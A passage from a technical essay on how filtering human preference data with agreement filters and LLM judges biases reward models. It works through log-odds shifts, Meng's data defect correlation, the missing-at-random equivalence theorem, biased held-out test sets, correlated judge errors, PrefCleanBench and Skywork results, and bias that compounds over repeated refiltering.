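An agreement rate is not enough to support that conclusion, because agreement also rises when a filter deletes sincere minority views. Suppose people are divided 70 to 30 in favour of A and nobody makes a mistake. A randomly chosen reviewer will agree with an unfiltered label 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). After the agreement filter in the example above, 95.5% of the labels favour A, and the reviewer will agree with 68% of them. Agreement rises by ten points although none of the deleted labels was wrong. The 86% figure probably reflects some removal of errors, especially as most of Skywork's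 labels came from models, but it cannot show how much.

### Filters that look only at features

If whether a pair is kept depends only on its recorded features, *k*₁ and *k*₀ are equal for every kind of pair. The shift is then ln(1) = 0, and filtering changes only the proportion of each kind in the data.

Suppose that half of 10,000 comparisons concern recipes, where 70% of people prefer the brief answer, and half concern health, where 30% do. A filter that screens prompts keeps 40% of the recipe questions and 90% of the health questions, regardless of which answer people chose. The kept data contains 2,000 recipe comparisons, still split 70 to 30, and 4,500 health comparisons, still split 30 to 70. Overall support for brevity falls from 50% to 42%, but a reward model that can distinguish recipes from health questions will learn both preferences correctly, with somewhat more random error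 on recipes.

A simulation in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) supports the distinction. Howe trained neural networks on selected data in which some regions had as little as a 5% chance of being kept. Because the outcomes were continuous, the bias was an inverse Mills ratio term rather than a log-odds shift. When selection depended only on recorded variables, the models' 90% prediction intervals worked as intended. When it also depended strongly on an unrecorded cause of the outcome, the intervals in the thinly sampled regions contained the outcome only 64% of the time. Reweighting the data by the exact keep probabilities, given the recorded variables, lowered this to 43%.

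Selection on features does cause harm when the reward model is too simple for the data. A model that could learn only one overall preference for brevity would learn a value between those for recipes and health, depending on how many examples of each it was trained on. In the example, it would learn a gap of −0.31 instead of 0.

Such a compromise can even reverse a conclusion. Fithian and Hastie invent a disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. They then fit a model with a single oatmeal effect for both groups. The estimated effect multiplies the odds of disease by 4.0 when the model is fit to the full population, but by 0.44 when it is fit to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Their sample was selected by outcome and not by features, but the underlying problem is the same. When a model can't fit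 everyone, its estimates depend on who is in the sample.

Modern reward models are large enough to tell recipes from health questions, but the Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences are sometimes circular, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the model fits the data best by scoring all three equally. If a filter removes every comparison between C and A, the model will fit the other two perfectly and predict that 69% of people prefer A to C, when only 40% do.

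That case also involves a loss of overlap, the condition that every kind of record has some chance of being kept. When a filter removes every record of one kind, the model has to extrapolate from other kinds, and the results may be accurate or inaccurate. For example, if a filter deletes all near-ties, the model has to infer how people choose between similar responses from the other comparisons.

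Raheja and Pochhi report a related theoretical result about coverage, which is how well the training data represents the responses a model might produce. To be sure of finding the best model, methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need data that covers the responses of every candidate model, while reinforcement learning that generates new responses during training needs coverage only of the best model's responses. Filtering may reduce this advantage, because the reward model that scores the new responses was trained on the data that the filter kept.

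### The error in the overall share

The log-odds formula applies to one kind of pair at a time. For an average over a whole dataset, such as the share of people who prefer brief answers, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved a simple identity:

average in the kept data − average in the target population = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of records kept, σ is the standard deviation of the label across the target population, and ρ is the correlation between a record's label and whether the filter keeps it. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The identity is pure algebra and holds for any selection method, provided the recorded labels are accurate.

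In the original example of brief and long answers, *f* is 0.75. If a "brief" label counts as 1 and a "long" label as 0, then σ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.346. The product is −0.346 × 0.577 × 0.5 = −0.10, which is the drop from 50% to 40%.

Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same typical error. For a share near one half, a random sample of 25 has a typical error of 0.10. The 7,500 kept records therefore give an estimate of the public's preference for brevity that is about as accurate as one from 25 records chosen at random.

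The larger dataset also makes the wrong estimate look reliable. An analyst who treated the 7,500 records as a random sample would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 41%, far from the true 50%. Collecting more data would narrow the interval around the same wrong value. Meng calls this the big data paradox, and *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) cites it as a warning to people who build machine-learning datasets by adding new sources.

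Much weaker selection can still remove most of the benefit of a large dataset. If a developer collected ten million comparisons and the filter kept 73.5% of the "brief" labels and 76.5% of the "long" ones, the share of "brief" labels would fall only from 50% to 49%. But the 7.5 million kept records would estimate the original share only about as accurately as 2,500 records chosen at random.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, where a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a survey would make 2.3 million responses only as informative as a random sample of about 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the same identity to large surveys about vaccination.

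A reward model can learn the right preferences even when filtering distorts the overall share of labels. In the example of recipes and health questions, the filter lowered the share of "brief" labels by nearly 8 points, so its 6,500 records are equivalent to about 42 random ones for estimating that share. Yet within each topic, whether the filter keeps a record is uncorrelated with its label, so a model that separates the topics learns the right preferences for both. The effective sample size therefore measures the damage to a summary of public opinion, while ln(*k*₁/*k*₀) measures the damage to the reward for a particular kind of pair. Calculating either one requires some knowledge of the labels that the filter rejected.

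## Why the kept data cannot show the filter's errors

The log-odds a developer calculates by counting the kept labels are the sum of people's true log-odds and the shift that the filter adds. Very different combinations of the two have the same sum, so the developer can't determine either one from the count.

### Two explanations for the same records

In the example of brief and long answers, people were evenly split and the filter favoured long answers. But a neutral filter would leave the same records if only 40% of people preferred brief answers.

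| | Biased filter | Neutral filter |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer the brief response | 50% | 40% |
| Keep probability, "brief" label | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Keep probability, "long" label | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Kept "brief" labels | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Kept "long" labels | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Rejected records | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Rejected "brief" labels | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected "long" labels | 500 | 1,500 |

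Once the developer deletes the rejected labels, nothing left in the dataset can show whether the filter was neutral or biased. The developer can safely train on the kept data if the filter was neutral, but if it was biased, training on that data will teach the model that people prefer long answers when they don't.

More data would not help, because the proportions are the same in both cases. For any one kind of comparison, the developer has three counts (kept "brief", kept "long" and rejected), which give only two independent proportions, too few to determine three unknowns (the true share and the two keep probabilities). In the example, any true share from 30% to 55% fits the records, and a later section treats this range as a worst-case bound. Recording more features would not help either, because the same ambiguity would exist within each topic or type of prompt.

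### The equivalence theorem

The same ambiguity affects clinical trials and surveys with missing answers. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every model with selection on unobservables, there is a missing-at-random model that fits the observed data equally well.

The proof splits a model of incomplete data into three parts: the frequency of each pattern of missing values, the distribution of the recorded values within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the recorded ones. The observed data provide information about only the first two, so an analyst can replace the third without changing the model's fit to those data.

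For a filter, the missing-at-random counterpart is simple. Among records with the same features, it divides the rejected labels in the same proportions as the kept ones:

rejected labels for A = rejected records × (kept labels for A / all kept labels)

In the example, this gives 2,500 × 3,000/7,500 = 1,000 rejected "brief" labels, so the neutral filter in the table is the counterpart of the biased one.

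Later work has made the theorem more precise. Molenberghs and colleagues also gave a general recipe that fills in the missing values from the original model's overall distribution. In the biased-filter case, opinion is evenly split, so the recipe would divide the rejected labels into 1,250 "brief" and 1,250 "long". This also fits the records, and it makes the true share of "brief" labels 42.5%. But it implies that the filter kept 71% of "brief" labels and 78% of "long" ones, so the labels are still not missing at random.

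In *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) explain that the recipe always reproduces the observed data but gives a missing-at-random model only under an extra condition. When a record can only be complete or lack its label, that condition holds only if the labels were already missing at random. They credit Robins and Gill (1997) with a version of the theorem that avoids this problem by letting the overall share change, as it does here from 50% to 40%.

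Only one missing-at-random explanation can fit the observed data, provided that every kind of record had some chance of being complete. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all methods that assume only this kind of missingness therefore converge on the same answer, whether or not the assumption is true. In the example, that answer is 40%. If a developer got 40% both by reweighting the data and by filling in the missing labels with predictions, the agreement would not be evidence that 40% was right.

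### What the theorem rules out

No goodness-of-fit test on the kept data alone can show whether the filter was biased. Such a test compares a model's predictions with the data, and the biased-filter and unbiased-filter explanations predict the same kept data. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) notes that validating a model of missingness requires the missing data.

When an agreement filter adds the judge's reward gap to people's, the filtered labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model if both people's and the judge's preferences do. A reward model can then fit these labels perfectly, so its fit doesn't reveal that part of the reward came from the judge.

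An analyst can sometimes rule out one of the two explanations by making stronger assumptions, such as a particular mathematical form for people's preferences. But the data cannot then show whether the assumed form is correct, as *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) points out.

Some missing-data assumptions have testable consequences. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) studies models with several partly missing variables, in which the assumptions leave fewer free parameters than the observed data could support. A poor fit would be evidence against those assumptions. With a single label that the filter either keeps or deletes, the missing-at-random model has exactly as many free parameters as the data can support, so it always fits.

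Molenberghs and colleagues illustrated the problem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, which the government ran a month before the vote on independence from Yugoslavia. Many people answered "don't know" to at least one question. Nine models, each with different assumptions about the missing answers, produced estimates from 74% to 89% for the share who would turn out and vote yes. Four of them reproduced the observed counts exactly but gave different predictions for the missing answers.

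Those four models all had the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gave 89.2%. The share in the actual vote was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues took this as support for assuming, in a main analysis, that data are missing at random. It is weaker support for assuming this about an agreement filter, which deletes labels because of the choices they record. Without the result of the vote, no one could have told from the survey which model was closest.

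### Why a filtered test set shares the bias

Developers usually test a reward model on records held out from training. If those records come from the kept data, the test set has the same bias as the training set.

Suppose a developer holds out 750 of the kept records, of which 300 are labeled "brief" and 450 "long". A model that predicts 40% support for brevity will look perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the filter was biased and the true share is 50%, a model that predicts 50% will look worse on these records, with an average loss of 0.693 against 0.673 for the 40% model. On a random sample of all 10,000 records, the 50% model would do better, with a loss of 0.693 against 0.714.

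An experiment in weather forecasting demonstrates the problem. Because heavy rain is rare and important, developers of short-range rain forecasts often include too many rainy periods in both their training and test data. In *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026) proved that selecting training cases by outcome distorts an ideal model's probabilities, and that a test set selected by the same rule rewards exactly that distortion. They then trained one model on rain-heavy data and another on representative data, and tested each model on both kinds.

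Both models appeared to forecast too little rain on the rain-heavy test set, but they forecast too much light rain on the representative one. A developer who relied on the rain-heavy test would have adjusted either model in the wrong direction. Most scores on that test were also best at the highest value of a tuning setting, while the main measures on representative data were best at the lowest.

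The effect on training was weaker than the theory predicts for an ideal model. The model trained on rain-heavy data forecast more rain, but it was still far from calibrated on a test set selected the same way. A filtered test set can therefore reveal ordinary training faults but not a bias it shares with the training data.

A model can also perform well on selected cases and badly on the rest. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a stent or bypass. Doctors can learn the state of a patient's arteries only through an invasive test, so the training data covered only patients who had the test. Among these patients, the models ranked someone who needed treatment above someone who did not 74–77% of the time. Among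 untested patients, the models did worse than guessing, ranking someone who later had a serious heart event above someone who did not 38–48% of the time.

The likely cause is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking recording for the test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms. A normal-looking recording can then become a sign of disease among tested patients, though it isn't one among patients in general. The researchers had to use different outcomes for the two groups, which may explain part of the gap in performance. In medicine, the related error in a test's measured accuracy is called verification bias, which is covered in the section after next.

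In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) found a similar problem in partly simulated data from a child-maltreatment hotline. A model trained only on cases that staff had investigated made errors that showed up only when the test set included cases that staff had confidently dismissed. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that this problem can also mislead regulators, because developers may report accuracy only for the cases with known outcomes.

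### Why annotators appear to agree more

As with the Skywork labels, higher agreement between annotators can come from removing dissent as well as errors. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on the helpfulness of responses on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, added annotators and removed outlying ratings, then to 0.791 after they dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators disagreed too much. They also drew their validation set from this filtered data and used it to choose between versions of their reward models.

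*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset that reached 0.890. The paper credits this partly to removing outlying ratings and heavily disputed samples, some of which the team considered "overly subjective". Better guidelines and training probably improved the labels in both datasets, so the removal of dissenting ratings is unlikely to explain the whole rise. These filters relied on disagreement between people, not on a learned judge.

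Researchers could study the missing disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because its creators had kept the individual ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of disagreement that Xu and colleagues cite, used all of these ratings, including those for samples left out of the public release. Annotators preferred different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Disagreement over length played a part in 44% of a sample of these cases that the researchers examined by hand.

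*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) also needed unfiltered data to find that methods for removing careless annotators distort the distribution of labels. It compared the labels left after filtering with the labels from all annotators who were not careless.

### Why a second judge may confirm the first

Having a second judge review the first one's decisions works poorly if the two make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

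Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the first judge is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. The second judge would therefore confirm about 60% of the first judge's wrong rejections. A judge with the same accuracy whose errors were independent of the first's would confirm 8%.

A less similar judge may not solve the problem. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models, but the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time. By the same kind of calculation, one of them would still confirm about 45% of the wrongful rejections.

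Adding more judges has limited value because judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different type of judge, a specialised decision model, tended to make errors on the same cases as language models.

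Shared errors can also hide the damage after training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers correct when they would have given the same answers. If a developer uses the same judge to filter the data and to evaluate the trained model, a preference the judge introduced may look like an improvement.

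### What each level of deletion removes

How much a developer can still learn about the filter's errors depends on what remains of the rejected records. Each row of the table includes the losses in the row above and adds more.

| What the developer deletes | What remains of the rejected records | Questions that become unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Prompts, responses and their number | Which responses did people prefer in the rejected pairs? Did the filter keep the two labels at different rates? |
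| Labels and features | Their number | Which topics, dialects or kinds of answer did the filter remove most often? What would new annotators think of the rejected pairs? |
| Everything, including the number | Nothing | What fraction of the data did the filter remove? How far could the rejected labels have changed the result? |

If the developer keeps the features of discarded records, they can still estimate the keep probability for each kind of record, though not for each label. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that predicting the selection decision has no missing-label problem, because the decision is known for every case.

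The first row has one exception. A strict agreement filter rejects a label only if it differs from the judge's choice. A developer who still has the texts and can reproduce the judge's choices exactly can therefore work out every deleted label.

Without the features, the developer cannot tell whether a topic is rare because users seldom raised it or because the filter removed it. In the earlier example, the kept data contained 2,000 recipe comparisons and 4,500 health comparisons, although the original numbers were equal.

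A researcher who doesn't know how many records the filter rejected can't tell whether the 7,500 kept labels are 75% of 10,000 or 1% of 750,000. In the second case, the true share of people who prefer brief answers could be anywhere from 0.4% to 99.4%. Outside researchers often lack this number because companies document their filtering poorly, as Chalkidis found.

### What can break the tie

The theorem applies to someone who has only the records that a filter kept. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) discusses the same problem with customer ratings, where whether a customer leaves a rating may depend on what the rating would be. Getting a single answer requires extra assumptions or other variables that carry information about the missing ratings.

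Data from outside the kept set can show whether the filter was biased. If the developer had saved 100 rejected records at random, about 80 would have "brief" labels with a biased filter, compared with 40 with a neutral one.

Letting a random fraction of records through regardless of the judge's verdict can also help. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which ranks language models from human comparisons, assumes that every pair of models has some chance of selection and that the label does not affect selection. Random selection can guarantee the first condition. An agreement filter violates the second, except for the records let through at random.

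Comparing different filters can also expose a bias. If a developer runs two filters on comparable batches, and support for brevity among the kept labels is 40% in one batch and 50% in the other, at least one filter must be biased. The choice of filter may serve as an instrument, a recorded variable that affects whether a record is kept but not what the person prefers.

Assumptions can take the place of such data, but the result is reliable only if the assumptions hold. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of judge verdicts that people have confirmed and try to identify which unreviewed verdicts people would also accept. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that, in a model's numerical representation of the text, the differences between better and worse responses point in roughly one direction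 and the judge's errors point elsewhere. The method improved agreement with human preferences in their experiments. But if some people sincerely want a different kind of answer from the majority, a method that relies on this assumption could treat their preferences as errors.

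## What filtering does to trained models, in one round and over several

A filter that biases a dataset can still improve the model trained on it, because it also removes misclicks, empty prompts and pairs in which both responses are bad. Researchers test which effect is larger by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered data. These comparisons mostly favour some form of filtering, but most also rely on learned judges to score the results.

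### The case for filtering

The broadest comparison is PrefCleanBench, the benchmark in which Yeh and Li tested their 13 cleaning methods. They applied each method to four preference datasets, used DPO to train Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the cleaned data, and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. People labelled Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and people and AI models together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF.

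The table shows the average reward that a separate reward model, which none of the filters used, gave to the trained models' responses.

| Treatment of the data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Flip if most of six reward models disagree | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
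| Remove if all six reward models disagree | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |

Removal by majority vote gave the highest average reward of any method on all four datasets. Yeh and Li repeated the test with eight training algorithms, and removal beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 comparisons. With four other base models, it helped every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight comparisons on the other two datasets.

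Filtering in general did less well. Cleaning raised the average reward in 22 of the 52 combinations of 13 methods and four datasets. The single GPT-4o judge improved results on three datasets but clearly worsened them on HelpSteer2. Removing suspect records worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons.

To see what the majority vote was removing, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 records it had flagged and 50 it had kept. The kept records tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged records had prompts that gave a model little information, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Deleting these probably does little harm, but Yeh and Li also report that some flagged records had correct labels.

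Liu and colleagues found that unfiltered data adds little even in large amounts. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small dataset they started with. Combining nearly all the popular public preference datasets gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. They also noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting, though they describe this as under-studied. If the effect holds up, it would be a reason to remove even sincere disagreement when the model being trained can represent only one set of preferences.

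Results from two other 2025 methods also favour selection. R.I.P. drops prompts whose losing response is poor or whose two responses differ widely in reward, and Selective DPO drops pairs that are too difficult for the model being trained. Both papers reported gains on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares responses, so these results also depend on a learned judge's preferences.

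### How PrefCleanBench scored the models

A reward model produced the average rewards in the table, and the filter that did best used a vote of reward models. Any biases the scoring model shares with the voting models could inflate that filter's score.

Suppose people are evenly split between brief and long answers, and the scorer gives long answers one extra point. A model trained on all the labels gives long answers half the time. A model trained on the filtered labels from the earlier example gives long answers 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 higher. The filter has only moved the model away from people's preferences and toward the long answers that the scorer rewards, but the higher reward makes this look like an improvement.

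Scoring with a reward model that was not one of the voters reduces this problem only if its preferences are independent of theirs. Yeh and Li chose their six voters from the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and removal by majority vote came first in six of eight comparisons. But one of these two scorers came from the same developer as one of the six voters. By that scorer's ratings, none of the 13 methods improved on the original UltraFeedback data.

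The second measure in PrefCleanBench is the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the new model's response at least as highly as the baseline's. Because ties count in the new model's favour, a rate above 50% doesn't show that cleaning helped. Two identical models that tied on 20% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 60% against the other. The rate was above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases, but the average reward was higher in only about half that many. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping labels by majority vote roughly halved the average reward, but the win-tie rate was still 55%.

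GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the filters, so it might have favoured models trained on data it had selected. The results show little sign of this. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o gave the model trained on its own selection a win-tie rate of only 47%, and all three reward models also rated that model below the baseline. The damage on HelpSteer2 is therefore one of the better-supported findings in the benchmark.

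Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare the baseline with the model trained after majority-vote removal, and checked its verdicts against human judgments on 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH. They describe the agreement as high but don't give the figure. Fifty prompts are too few to detect a modest bias, and the check covered only one filter on one dataset.

The benchmark also has no error bars, which makes one of its results hard to interpret. The unanimous rule removes only records that all six reward models dispute, a subset of those the majority rule removes, so one would expect its score to fall between the scores for no cleaning and majority removal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, it scored 3.273, far below both. The extra records that the majority rule removes could have been especially harmful, or the training run could have gone badly. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

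For filters that need a removal rate, Yeh and Li tried four rates and reported the best result, which also makes those methods look better than they are. On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell steadily as the reward-gap filter removed more data, from 4.109 with none removed to 3.731 with 40% removed.

Their explanation of why voting beat GPT-4o is also doubtful. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and so keeps the record about half the time, while six judges give mixed votes and are more likely to remove it. But the majority rule removes a record only if at least four of the six disagree with the label. If each judge chose at random, this would happen 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. The majority rule could remove more of these records than a single judge only if the reward models tended to disagree with the human label.

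Yeh and Li acknowledge that none of these measurements shows how much reliable feedback the filters deleted, or what share of the unreliable records they caught. They suggest building a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

### What happens when developers remove disagreement

Two studies have looked more directly at what disagreement contributes. Both selected human ratings by how well the raters agreed with one another or with themselves, and neither tested a learned judge.

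In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 responses for toxicity on a five-point scale, and they disagreed on most of them. The researchers used the ratings in five ways to train seven models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the models' scores before this training.

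| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training only on unanimous ratings had by far the weakest effect. Much of this may be due to the loss of data. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the 1,761 responses, which would leave only around 260. The rule dropped a response even if one person chose "agree" and another "strongly agree".

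The amount of data is a less likely explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both methods start with one rating for each of the 1,761 responses. Averaging still reduced toxicity by nearly 50% more than majority voting did. An average reflects how strongly the minority disagreed, which a majority rating discards. Majority voting worked only slightly better than using one person's rating.

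These results show that ratings a consensus filter would delete can be useful for training. They don't show that the models trained on all ratings better reflected what people think, because the outcome measured was a toxicity score from another language model. Ali and colleagues compared that model's scores with two experts' judgments on 50 responses and found 85% agreement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators. They used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. To measure each person's consistency, they compared how much the person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's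 verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The verdicts changed because the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. Their ratings were 13.19 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the shift that filtering causes.

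The 18.6% figure may also overstate the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The 17 prompts alone would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts together would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure combines both counts, dropping the inconsistent annotators would have changed the verdict for only about 11% of prompts.

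Ghafouri and colleagues see such filtering as a way to remove answers that don't reflect a real opinion, and they have some evidence that such answers are common. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But people whose judgments depend more on context would also look inconsistent by this measure, and dropping them would remove a sincere and more lenient view.

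Annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference in consistency. A developer could therefore drop the less consistent half, find that the remaining annotators had much the same backgrounds as the full group, and miss the shift toward stricter judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train models on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

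### Filters retrained on their own output

A developer can train a new reward model on filtered data and use that model as the judge in the next round of filtering. An error in the first round can then affect every later round. How the error develops depends on whether the developer filters the surviving records again or collects new labels.

In the example of brief and long answers, people were evenly split, but only 40% of the 7,500 records left by the first filter favoured brevity. Suppose the developer trains a new judge on those records, and it learns to match that proportion, picking the brief answer 40% of the time regardless of the person's choice. The developer then filters the same 7,500 records, keeping only those where the new judge agrees with the person. This keeps 40% of the 3,000 "brief" labels (1,200) and 60% of the 4,500 "long" labels (2,700). Support for brevity falls to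 1,200 out of 3,900, or 30.8%.

The table shows what happens over further rounds when the developer trains a new judge on the labels kept from each round. The last column shows the results if the developer instead collects 10,000 new human labels each round and filters those.

| Filter | Records left after refiltering survivors | "Brief" share after refiltering survivors | "Brief" share with new labels each round |
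|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,500 | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 3,900 | 30.8% | 40% |
| Third | 2,238 | 16.5% | 40% |
| Fourth | 1,622 | 3.8% | 40% |

An agreement filter adds the judge's log-odds to those already in the data. A judge trained on the remaining data has the same log-odds as that data, so each refiltering doubles them, from −0.405 to −0.811 and then −1.622. After four filters, the dataset shows near-unanimous support for long answers, even though nobody's opinion has changed and every remaining label is genuine.

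With new labels, the filter adds −0.405 to a fresh log-odds of 0 in every round, so the error from the first filter persists without growing. This holds only if people are evenly split. If 60% of people preferred brief answers, the first filter would reduce that to 50%, but each later round would add people's own log-odds again, giving 60%, then 69%, then 77%. The second round would match people's actual preference by coincidence, and later rounds would exaggerate it.

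The process would be faster with a judge that always picks the response it scores higher. If such a judge had learned only a general preference for long answers, it would delete all the remaining "brief" labels in the second round. A judge that had memorised its training records would delete almost nothing.

### Where repeated filtering ends

Refiltering survivors in the example has three fixed points, or states that another round leaves unchanged: no support for brevity, an even split, and unanimous support. The even split is unstable. If the share supporting brevity starts even slightly below 50%, it falls toward zero, and if it starts slightly above, it rises toward 100%. The first filter's lean therefore determines which extreme the dataset approaches.

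*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for generative models that train repeatedly on selected samples of their own output. If a reward model guides the selection, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward. This is desirable if the reward model captures what people want, but if it is biased toward length, retraining optimises for that bias as well.

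*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users select a model's outputs, and seeing those outputs gradually changes what the users like. When the model trains only on selected outputs, initial biases grow until a single output dominates, and which one depends on which had the early advantage. With enough reference data (data from outside the loop), the system reaches the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

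These theorems concern a model's outputs and do not cover filters on human comparisons, but unfiltered labels have a similar effect in the brief-and-long example. Suppose each round's dataset combines new, unfiltered labels with labels kept from the previous round. If the new labels make up 20% of the dataset, support for brevity still falls, but it settles at about 11% instead of zero. If they make up 60%, support rises from 40% to 42% in the next round and gradually returns to 50%. The threshold between these outcomes is 50% new labels, because each refiltering roughly doubles a small gap between support and an even split, and the new labels have to cancel that growth. A less aggressive filter would require fewer new labels.

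Reference data helps only if it doesn't have the same bias. Labels that have passed through the original filter would pull the dataset toward 40% rather than 50%.

### Skywork's eight rounds

The closest real test of repeated filtering is an experiment by Liu and colleagues on their own pipeline. In each of eight rounds, they added preference pairs, filtered them and trained a reward model on all the data accumulated so far. They compared their usual human-guided procedure with an automatic version, in which the language models that settled disputed labels saw no human-verified examples. The table shows scores averaged over several reward-model benchmarks.

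| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Automatic filtering | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Automatic filtering, with some labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human-guided filtering, with some labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Automatic filtering levelled off at 74–75, while the full human-guided procedure reached 83. The full procedure also flipped some labels, and without flipping the comparison is 79.0 against 74.2. Flipping added four points when people guided the process but lowered the score in six of the eight rounds when they didn't. This may explain why flipping did so badly in PrefCleanBench, where no one verified that the flagged labels were wrong. (The next section covers a human check of Skywork's flipped pairs.)

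Selection bias could have contributed to the plateau, but the experiment cannot show how much because the two procedures differed in label quality as well as in which records they kept. Skywork's annotators could use search engines and other AI models to check facts and code, and the pipeline searched for new examples that resembled the reward model's past mistakes.

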